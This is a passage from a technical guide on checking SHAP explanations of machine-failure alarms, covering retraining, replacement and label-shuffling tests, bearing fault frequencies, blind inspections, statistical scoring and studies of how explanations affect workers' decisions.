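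A ranking can change even if every explanation describes its own model correctly. Balfaqih and Arief also compared different types of model whose accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, and the models' top-five lists had an average overlap of only 0.44. This disagreement counts against using any one of the explanations to draw conclusions about the machine. If the sensors that change places are near-duplicates, the team should group them and compare again.

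Adding a little noise to the readings cannot replace retraining. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict how many cycles an engine has left, using C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet-engine records from NASA. They explained the networks with three methods other than SHAP. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each reading as the input changes from a baseline to the actual record. Occlusion blanks a few readings at a time and measures the change in the prediction. The third method uses attention weights, which set how much each moment counts in a type of network called a transformer.

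When one study added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal spread, the rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.98 for all three explanation methods. Retraining one network with another seed lowered the correlation to 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The retraining result comes from a single pair of networks compared on 40 engines, so the exact figures may not carry over to tree models and SHAP. But a team that tested only with noise could badly overestimate how stable its explanations are.

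The results for tree models can be much better. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used XGBoost and Tree SHAP to predict whether students would answer a question correctly. Their rankings of 13 inputs correlated at 0.989 or higher across splits, seeds and both variants of Tree SHAP. They caution that a stable ranking over all students doesn't show that any one student's explanation is stable. A maintenance team should therefore check whether explanations are stable for individual alarms as well as for fleet averages.

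Their splits also mixed early and late records. Splits like these can't reveal a seasonal proxy such as outside temperature, so a plant also needs to train on other seasons. Even that would miss some proxies, because operators who slow down overheating machines do so all year, and low speed could therefore rank first in every retrained model.

### 4. Replace the leading readings

An analyst can test an explanation by replacing the readings that have the largest positive SHAP values with values from a healthy machine in similar conditions, then running the model again. The analyst then repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen readings. If the score hardly falls in the first test, or random replacements lower it just as much, that counts against the explanation.

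For the milling alarm, raising the speed from 1,350 to 1,400 rpm takes it over the 1,380 rpm limit given by the UCI Machine Learning Repository. At an unchanged torque of 50 Nm, the power rises from about 7,070 to 7,330 W, still well below the 9,000 W limit, so the change doesn't cause a power failure instead. A model that follows the rules exactly would clear the alarm. The table shows what happens if each reading in turn takes a value from an ordinary job:

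| Reading | From | To | Temperature difference | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 302.5 K | 300 K | 10.8 K | Clears |
| Speed | 1,350 rpm | 1,500 rpm | 8.3 K | Clears |
| Process temperature | 310.8 K | 310 K | 7.5 K | Stays |
| Process temperature | 310.8 K | 312.5 K | 10 K | Clears |
| Torque | 50 Nm | 40 Nm | 8.3 K | Stays |
| Tool wear | 100 min | 50 min | 8.3 K | Stays |
| Product quality | L | M | 8.3 K | Stays |

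The two rows for process temperature show why the replacement value has to be consistent with the other readings. Using the average of 310 K makes the fault worse, because a healthy process would be at about 312.5 K on such a warm day.

The table also shows that one alarm proves little when there are only six inputs. With 312.5 K as the process temperature, three of the six replacements clear the alarm, so replacing a randomly chosen sensor's reading would clear it half the time. Replacing two readings would clear it for 12 of the 15 possible pairs. The comparison is informative only over many alarms or with many more sensors.

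Balfaqih and Arief tested a model with 47 inputs. Replacing the five inputs ranked highest by SHAP with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random inputs. But 43 of the inputs were yes-or-no columns, and no real shipment has an average such as 0.3 in one of these. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn from the training data, and the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. They drew each value separately, so a shipment could still end up with two destination countries. The comparison with random inputs was also a weak test, because most of those inputs marked a single country and had little effect on most shipments.

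Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with a deletion curve, which shows how the prediction changes as more of the top-ranked readings are blanked out. With the top 20% blanked out, the predicted remaining life changed by about 35 cycles when either Integrated Gradients or occlusion ranked the readings, and by 13 cycles when attention weights did. The attention weights came from a different network than the other two rankings, so some of the gap may reflect the networks rather than the explanations. The test also had no random ranking for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea to an XGBoost model of the AI4I data, but they ranked the inputs by XGBoost's own importance measure and gave no figures for the change.

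A sound explanation can seem to fail in two cases. If a machine meets the rules for two failure modes at once, correcting only one leaves the alarm on, so the team should try replacing the leading readings together. And if the alarm threshold is 2.4%, a replacement that cuts the probability from 62% to 5% has a large effect but doesn't clear the alarm, so the team should record the change in probability as well as whether the alarm cleared.

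A pass is weaker evidence for marginal SHAP than it seems, because its values are themselves averages over replacements of this kind. A pass also doesn't show that the same change would work on the machine. At constant power, raising the real speed to 1,400 rpm would lower the torque to about 48 Nm, and the temperatures could change too. In the plant with the weak coolant pump, raising the speed would have caused more failures.

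### 5. Remove a sensor and retrain

Another check is to delete the column of the sensor that SHAP ranks highest, retrain the model, compare it with the original on records that neither has seen, and then repeat the process with randomly chosen columns. Retraining avoids a weakness of the replacement test, in which the model may react to an unfamiliar combination of readings rather than to the loss of information.

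Padi and colleagues tested SHAP's ranking by removing inputs and measuring the chance that their model scored a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. Guessing would give 0.5. On their larger dataset, the model reached 0.777 with all 13 inputs, 0.647 without the top five by SHAP value, and an average of 0.750 without five random inputs. Two older ways of ranking inputs did about as well as SHAP. One was permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures how much worse the model gets. Removing its top seven inputs lowered the result to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for SHAP's top seven. The test therefore supports SHAP's ranking as reasonable, but doesn't show that it is the best or the only reasonable one.

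If a model gets better without its top input, the team should look for leakage or other errors in the data. In an early version of Padi and colleagues' smaller dataset, a question that tested several skills appeared in several rows, all with the same answer. A student's "previous" answers could then include the one the model had to predict. The model scored 0.805 without its top input and 0.817 without its top two. After they removed the duplicates, the score fell at every step. The removal test had also exposed an earlier error, in which a measure of difficulty gave away the answers in the training data. That column had 36% of the total SHAP importance, while the model's score on new students had dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63.

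Correlated sensors make the results harder to interpret. In the milling data, a model without speed could use torque as a substitute in the heat-dissipation rule, so it might lose little accuracy even if the original model relied heavily on speed. Removing both speed and torque would prevent this substitution, but would also remove information the model needs to predict power and overstrain failures. The two temperatures are just as strongly correlated, but neither can replace the other because the rule depends on the small difference between them.

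The team should count missed failures separately for each failure mode, holding the number of false alarms constant. Overall accuracy would hide missed failures, because missing all 115 heat-dissipation failures would lower it by at most 1.15 percentage points.

A large drop in performance after retraining the model without a sensor shows that the remaining sensors can't fully replace it, but not that the original model used that sensor for a particular alarm or that the sensor measures a cause.

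### 6. Shuffle the failure labels

One check is to reassign the failure labels to records at random, keeping the number of failures the same, then retrain the model and explain the same alarms again. The new model has learned only noise, so its explanations should differ from the original ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this test and suggests measuring the similarity with a rank correlation.

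One shuffle isn't enough for six inputs, because a random ranking would match the real model's top input one time in six and its top three, in any order, one time in 20. The shuffled rankings may also favor some inputs over others, because a tree can split torque at many values, while product quality has only three. If the real model's ranking resembles the average ranking over, say, 20 shuffles, it may reflect the format of the columns more than the failures.

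*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists published results of this label-shuffling test for several methods that explain image classifiers. One of the methods failed. The paper lists no results for Tree SHAP, which would probably pass easily because it calculates its values from the trees, and shuffling the labels changes the trees.

The test may be more useful for checking the people who read the explanations. A waterfall plot from a shuffled model also has bars that add up to the score, with a real sensor at the top. The team could show mechanics a mix of real and shuffled explanations without saying which is which. If the mechanics find both equally convincing, their approval of the real ones is not evidence. This comparison would have strengthened the steel-mill study, where a single expert judged the explanations.

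Shuffling can also reveal leakage between the training and test data. Suppose a team gives each bearing a random label, applies it to all of that bearing's records, and retrains the model. If the model predicts these labels well on the test records, it must be recognizing individual bearings, since the labels have nothing to do with faults.

If the real explanations differ from the shuffled ones, the model has probably learned a genuine pattern in its records, though that pattern could be the plant's replacement schedule.

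### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for reporting any explanation of this kind. For the milling alarm, a completed version might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, version and training period; log-odds of failure |
| Inputs | Six columns, with the two temperatures also shown as a group |
| Reference data | 500 healthy records with the same product quality |
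| Treatment of missing inputs | Marginal |
| Method of calculation | Tree SHAP |
| Guarantees | Values add up to the score; unused inputs get zero |
| Approximation and randomness | Range of each value over five background samples |
| Sanity check | Similarity to explanations from models with shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Change in score after replacement; overlap of top three after retraining |
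| Known weaknesses | Credit is divided between the temperatures according to the background |

Two entries need more care than Sarpong and Commey's examples suggest. Their sample report for Tree SHAP uses 1,000 reference records, and its claim of no sampling error is true only for those records. Another 1,000 would give slightly different values. Their table of guarantees also says that Tree SHAP gives the same values to any two models that always produce the same output, but *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* disproves this for the path-dependent variant.

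Nguyen and colleagues recommend a shorter file for maintenance engineers, containing the model's error on standard test data, a deletion curve, and the agreement between models trained with different seeds. Neither list includes the alarm threshold. A maintenance team should add it, because without it nobody can repeat the replacement test and check whether the alarm clears.

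## Checks against the machine

A team can fill in that whole record from the office, but somebody has to inspect the machine to learn whether an explanation fits the fault. The inspection is much more useful if the team has written down beforehand what it expects to find.

### From an attribution to a hypothesis that can fail

"Vibration contributed most to this alarm" describes a model, so a mechanic's findings inside the machine can't contradict it. A hypothesis about the machine specifies the failing component, the failure mechanism, the other signs that this mechanism should produce, and the order in which they should appear. For a motor, the hypothesis might be that there is a pit in the outer race of the drive-end bearing, the fixed ring that the balls roll against. Each ball would hit the pit as it passes, so the vibration should peak at the rate at which balls pass. This peak should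 have appeared before the overall vibration rose, and any heat should have come last. The hypothesis is doubtful if the heat came first, and wrong if a mechanic opens the bearing and finds a smooth race.

Now suppose a real milling machine gave the readings of the heat-dissipation alarm, and SHAP gave most of the credit to air temperature and speed. At least three hypotheses are worth writing down:

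| Hypothesis | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The process is barely warmer than the air, and the spindle is slow | Other thermometers show the same small gap |
| The process thermometer reads too low | Another thermometer shows about 312.5 K, normal for such a warm day |
| The coolant pump is weak | The process is hotter than usual for this air temperature |

The pump hypothesis already looks doubtful, because the process temperature reading is 1.7 K lower than usual for this air temperature. The other two hypotheses would produce exactly the same record, so an engineer can tell them apart with a second thermometer but not with any variant of SHAP.

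### Listing the failure modes first

Many plants already have a document that helps with this step. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of a machine's parts, the ways in which each can fail, the effects of each failure and how somebody would notice it. To use it with SHAP, engineers add the signals that should respond to each failure mode. Part of such a table for an electric motor might be:

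| Failure mode | First sign | Later signs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit in a bearing's outer race | Peak at the outer-race frequency | Overall vibration, then heat | The peak stays put when the speed changes |
| Unbalanced rotor | Peak at the shaft speed | Overall vibration | The peak is no larger than on a healthy motor |
| Poor lubrication | Broad high-frequency noise | Heat, overall vibration, then pits | Fresh grease makes no difference |
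| Loose vibration sensor | Sudden change in one channel | None | Neighbouring sensors change too |

Overall vibration could rise in every row, so a high SHAP value for it hardly narrows the search. A high value for an input that belongs to only one row would narrow it much more.

The engineers should finish the table before anyone sees the SHAP plot. In the semiconductor field experiment, by contrast, the experts explained the poor machines only after seeing the results. A team can add a row later, but it should judge that row only on alarms raised after the addition.

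SHAP sometimes gives the top rank to an input that no row in the table of failure modes connects to a failure, such as the outdoor temperature. Either the table lacks a failure mode or the model relies on a proxy, and both are worth knowing before a crew orders parts.

### An outer-race fault in a motor bearing

Hypotheses about bearings can be unusually precise, because a bearing's geometry determines how often a ball hits a given defect. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* provides recordings from a two-horsepower motor whose bearings had defects of known size and position. The drive-end bearing has 9 balls, each 0.3126 inches in diameter, and the circle through their centres (the pitch circle) is 1.537 inches across.

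*HUST bearing* (2023), which introduced another set of bearing recordings, gives the standard formula for how often balls pass a point on the outer race:

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\theta\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the shaft's rotations per second, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter and $\theta$ the contact angle, which is zero for this bearing. At 1,797 rpm the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, so

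$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{9 \times 29.95}{2}\left(1-\frac{0.3126}{1.537}\right) \approx 107.4 \text{ Hz}$$

The ring of balls turns at about 0.4 times the speed of the shaft, and nine balls pass the defect on each turn of the ring, so the defect takes about 3.585 hits for every turn of the shaft. Other faults have their own multiples:

| Source of vibration | Multiple of shaft speed | At 1,797 rpm | At 1,730 rpm |
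|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-race defect | 3.585 | 107.4 Hz | 103.4 Hz |
| Ball defect (hitting both races) | 4.714 | 141.2 Hz | 135.9 Hz |
| Inner-race defect | 5.415 | 162.2 Hz | 156.1 Hz |
| Fourth multiple of the shaft speed | 4 | 119.8 Hz | 115.3 Hz |

The second speed comes from a heavier-load recording that *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) uses as its example of an outer-race fault. A model's column for vibration at exactly 107 Hz would measure the wrong frequency in that recording, so engineers should calculate the frequency for such columns from the measured speed.

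The peak often doesn't stand out in the raw signal. Each hit makes the surrounding metal ring at a much higher frequency, and the defect determines how often the ringing starts. Engineers therefore use envelope analysis, in which they isolate the ringing, trace how its strength rises and falls, and compute the spectrum of that trace. In *HUST bearing*, a healthy bearing showed no clear peaks at the fault frequencies. For an outer-race defect, *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) found peaks at the fault frequency and at two and three times that frequency. On the Case Western motor, those would be at about 107, 215 and 322 Hz.

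Measurements can match the formula closely. *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) reports a peak at 107.65 Hz in one of the Case Western outer-race recordings. An error of only 5 rpm in the stated speed would account for the difference from the calculated frequency.

A missing peak is weaker evidence, particularly early on. Other vibration often masks the fault frequency, and its higher multiples blur when the balls slip. Li and colleagues also studied a test in which four bearings ran on one shaft at 2,000 rpm for almost seven days, until the outer race of one failed. After about three and a half days, a standard envelope analysis showed no evident fault frequency. They searched the same record for frequencies with both strong peaks and many multiples. They ruled out a strong peak at 246 Hz because it had few multiples,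 and identified the remaining candidate, 230.4 Hz, as the outer-race fault.

(This is apparently the run-to-failure test that Brito and colleagues used, since the dates allow for the same 984 records. Brito and colleagues dated the fault from record 531, and Li and colleagues found it in record 510, three and a half hours earlier.)

Ball defects are harder to confirm. A ball spins as it rolls, so its defect doesn't hit the races at regular intervals. Li and colleagues warn that recordings of ball faults often also show signs of outer-race and inner-race faults. A mechanic who finds a 107 Hz peak on this motor has good evidence of an outer-race defect but should still check the balls.

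### Explanations in terms of fault frequencies

Some researchers build this kind of physical reference into the explanation itself. Their examples so far mostly use neural networks that take the raw vibration signal as input, where ordinary SHAP values are hard to interpret. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* that these values mainly highlight the moments of impact, which don't reveal which parts are hitting each other.

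*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more informative alternative. Its method converts the signal into a grid in which each cell represents a pair of frequencies, the ringing frequency and the rate at which the ringing repeats. SHAP treats the cells as inputs, and each time it changes some of them, the method converts the grid back into an ordinary signal, so the network needs no retraining. Both frequencies matter because different faults can share one of them. An explanation for an outer-race fault might be "ringing near 3,900 Hz, repeated 107 times a second", and an engineer can compare the second number with the value from the formula.

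The grid can have thousands of cells, so SHEP speeds up the calculation by grouping neighbouring cells into patches and evaluating only two cases for each patch, removing it and adding it. But large patches lose detail. On the Case Western motor at 1,797 rpm, a patch more than 12 Hz wide could contain both the outer-race frequency and the fourth multiple of the shaft speed, and an engineer couldn't then use its SHAP value to tell a damaged bearing from a shaft problem.

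These values still describe the network rather than the machine. A network that recognizes individual bearings, like those Vieira and colleagues tested, could rely on 107 Hz for the wrong reason. An engineer should therefore check that the signal has a peak at 107 Hz and that the peak's frequency changes with rotational speed.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (July 2026) argues that attribution methods provide no theoretical value to compare against. Its neural network, DENet, outputs a fault type and a fault frequency. The software compares this frequency with the one calculated from the bearing's geometry and speed. A large difference suggests that the diagnosis is wrong.

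This signal worked, but less well than the network's own confidence score. On two public datasets, it ranked a wrong diagnosis as more suspicious than a right one 97.0% and 87.1% of the time, against 98.3% and 96.9% for the confidence score. The paper recommends using it alongside the confidence score, because it still helped to separate right from wrong diagnoses when the network was confident.

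The comparison is also not fully independent, because the same network outputs both the fault class and the frequency. If DENet learned the theoretical frequency for each fault in training, as seems likely, it could misclassify a fault as "outer race" and still output the frequency that matches that class. The average error of about 6 Hz is small enough to distinguish an outer-race fault from an inner-race one, but it exceeds the 4 Hz shift between the two speeds in the table. An envelope spectrum computed directly from the signal is a better check.

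DENet's results also go to a language model that writes the maintenance report. When the model was given only detailed instructions, 10 to 12% of its reports contained claims that the results didn't support. Further training reduced this to 2%. A team that uses such a system should keep the measured frequencies beside the text.

Tree models can give explanations in physical terms without these additional techniques. If the table has columns for the envelope's strength at the outer-race, inner-race and shaft frequencies, as in the method of Brito and colleagues, ordinary Tree SHAP gives each column a value.

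### Independent measurements and blind inspections

A second measurement is independent only if it doesn't share a sensor, a cable or a calculation with the alarm. Reading the same thermometer on another screen therefore doesn't confirm the alarm. For a bearing, a crew could put a portable vibration meter on the housing or look for metal particles in the lubricant.

The instrument also has to be precise enough. The milling alarm's temperature difference is only 0.3 K below the limit, and two thermometers that are each accurate to 0.5 K could give a difference that is off by as much as 1 K. The crew can largely solve this by first putting both probes in the same place and correcting for any gap between their readings. The speed is easier to check because 1,350 rpm is 30 rpm below the limit, a difference that an ordinary tachometer can measure.

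An inspection is a stronger test of a SHAP explanation if the mechanic hasn't seen the explanation. A mechanic who has just read "outer race" may find slight wear there, record it as the cause and stop looking. In a blind inspection, the mechanic gets the machine's number and a checklist that covers every row of the FMEA table, and completes the checklist before seeing the SHAP plot. This takes longer than following a hint, so a plant would do it only for a random sample of alarms, and never where holding back a warning could endanger someone.

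Mechanics can also miss real faults, so a "no fault found" result doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* ranks these missed faults as the greatest concern because the faulty equipment goes back into service. Mechanics can also repair a healthy part, which wastes money and can add wear or introduce new errors. A team can have a second mechanic repeat some of the inspections and can monitor the machines for a fixed period, such as 30 days, before closing a case.

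### Seeded faults and safe changes

On a test rig, engineers can create the fault themselves. Case Western Reserve University used electrical sparks to cut defects between 0.007 and 0.040 inches across (about 0.2 to 1 mm) in the inner race, the outer race or a ball, then ran the motor under loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. The smallest outer-race defects were in the middle of the load-carrying zone, at right angles to it, or opposite it. These three positions make a good test of an explanation, which should point to the outer race in every case even though the balls hit the defect with different force.

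A plant that builds such a test should keep the seeded bearings out of the training data. It should also seed some faults outside the bearing, such as a small weight on the rotor or a loose sensor, because a model that attributes every fault to the bearing would get a perfect score on a rig with only bearing faults. Even then, good results on the rig may not carry over to the plant, because seeded faults differ from natural wear.

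The crew can sometimes test a hypothesis on a machine in production by changing an operating condition and checking whether the signs change as predicted. If the motor slows from 1,797 to 1,730 rpm, a peak caused by an outer-race fault should move from 107.4 to 103.4 Hz. A peak that stays at 107.4 Hz has another source. Swapping the cables of two identical thermometers is an even safer test. If the odd reading moves to the other channel, the thermometer is at fault, and if it stays, the channel is at fault.

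A physical change can have a different effect from editing the record. Lowering the air temperature to 300 K in the record cleared the milling alarm because the process temperature stayed the same, which widened the difference between the two. But in the milling data the process temperature follows the air temperature, so cooling the workshop by 2.5 K would cool the process by the same amount and leave the difference at 8.3 K.

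The crew should first ask what the change would do if the hypothesis were wrong. Speeding up the machine with the weak coolant pump, for example, would have caused more failures. Reducing the load is usually safer than increasing it. Changing one thing at a time and then changing it back also helps, because a sign that disappears with the change and returns when it is reversed is unlikely to be a coincidence.

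### Scoring the explanations

After enough inspections, the team can count how often the explanations were right. It has to define "right" in advance, for example as "the highest-ranked group of sensors belongs to the failure mode that the mechanic found". Suppose this was true in 12 of 20 inspections that found a fault, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for a proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ cases is

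$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

which here gives about 39 to 78%.

The score also needs a baseline for comparison. If outer-race wear causes 45% of the faults in this plant, a mechanic who always names it will be right 45% of the time without any model. That figure is well inside the interval, so the 20 inspections don't show that SHAP does better. A method with a true rate of 45% would get at least 12 out of 20 right about 13% of the time.

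Comparing both answers on the same machines is fairer, because some faults are easy for either method. The 20 cases might divide like this:

| | Commonest fault is right | Commonest fault is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP is right | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP is wrong | 3 | 5 |

Only the nine cases where one method was right and the other wrong help show which is better. SHAP was right in six of them, and if the two methods were equally accurate, it would be right in at least six about a quarter of the time.

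With 45 inspections and the same 60%, the lower end of the interval would be just above the 45% baseline. A team that wants a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from that baseline would need about 85 inspections. Only inspections that find a fault count, so if three in four alarms are false, the team would need roughly 340 alarms. A single machine may never produce that many, so plants will usually have to pool data from machines of the same type.

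The sensor furthest from its normal range for the job is also worth scoring, as a simpler baseline than the most common fault. Identifying it requires neither SHAP nor a tree model.

### Inspecting machines that raised no alarm

Mechanics should also inspect machines without alarms, because otherwise nobody knows how common the same faults are on them. Suppose mechanics find outer-race wear on 12 of 20 machines whose explanations pointed to the bearing. If they also find it on 11 of 20 machines of the same age that raised no alarm, the result is mostly evidence that old bearings wear, and it gives the explanations little support. The machines without alarms should be chosen at random from those doing similar work, and the mechanics shouldn't know which machines raised alarms.

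Randomly inspecting machines that didn't trigger an alarm is a poor way to count missed failures when the model misses few. In the milling test by Dhande and colleagues, the random forest raised no alarm for about 1,730 of the 2,000 records, and only two of those were failures. A hundred random inspections would probably have found neither failure. Counting later breakdowns works better, as long as the plant keeps the model's scores for machines that didn't trigger an alarm.

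### What false alerts cost

These checks take up the time of the same mechanics who respond to the alarms. Boeing (2019), in a presentation on predictive maintenance, weighs the cost of inspections that find no fault against the cost of unscheduled work that an alert could have avoided. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* gives an example of how easily the inspection cost can be the larger of the two. A company's equipment needed servicing about four times a year, at around $1,500 a time. The company's model predicted a quarter of the breakdowns and saved a little over 10% on each, but had a false-positive rate of about 10%.

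The mildest reading of the 10% figure is that one alarm in ten was false. Nine correct predictions at $150 each would then save $1,350, and one wasted visit at the full price would cancel that saving. If 10% is instead the share of healthy machines that triggered an alarm, the loss would be far larger.

False alerts also make crews less willing to act on later alerts. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, from October 2026, reports that aircraft maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. An explanation that doesn't identify the fault could still be worth producing if it helped crews dismiss false alerts without dismissing real ones.

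### Whether explanations improve workers' decisions

Three of the researchers behind the semiconductor experiment have tested something close to this, though with images instead of sensor readings and heatmaps instead of SHAP. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. The results cover 48 workers and 9,600 judgements:

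| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI results accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of good and defective boards that the worker judged correctly.)

The heatmaps helped workers without slowing them down, as both groups took about five seconds per board. Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI, while those with heatmaps beat it by less than a point on average, so most of the gain came from catching up with it. The AI's scores imply that it missed two defects and rejected three good boards, so the figures for wrong AI results depend on only five boards per worker.

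In a second experiment, with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the lower rate could be a quirk of those images. It could also mean that a plausible heatmap makes a wrong answer more convincing.

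The factory result may not carry over to SHAP values for a machine alarm. A heatmap marks a place on the board, so the worker can look there and compare it with a picture of a good board. Both groups had that picture. A SHAP value for torque doesn't show a mechanic where to look. The factory AI was also right far more often than a typical maintenance model. About 3 of the 29 boards it flagged were good, while three in four of the milling alarms were false.

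The same design would work for maintenance crews. A plant could randomly assign each alarm to be shown with the score alone, with the score and its SHAP values, or with a plain list of the readings furthest from normal. It would record how often crews chose the right repair under each condition, how long the work took, and how many machines needed repair again within a month. If crews did no better with SHAP values than with the plain list, the plant could stop computing SHAP values for them.
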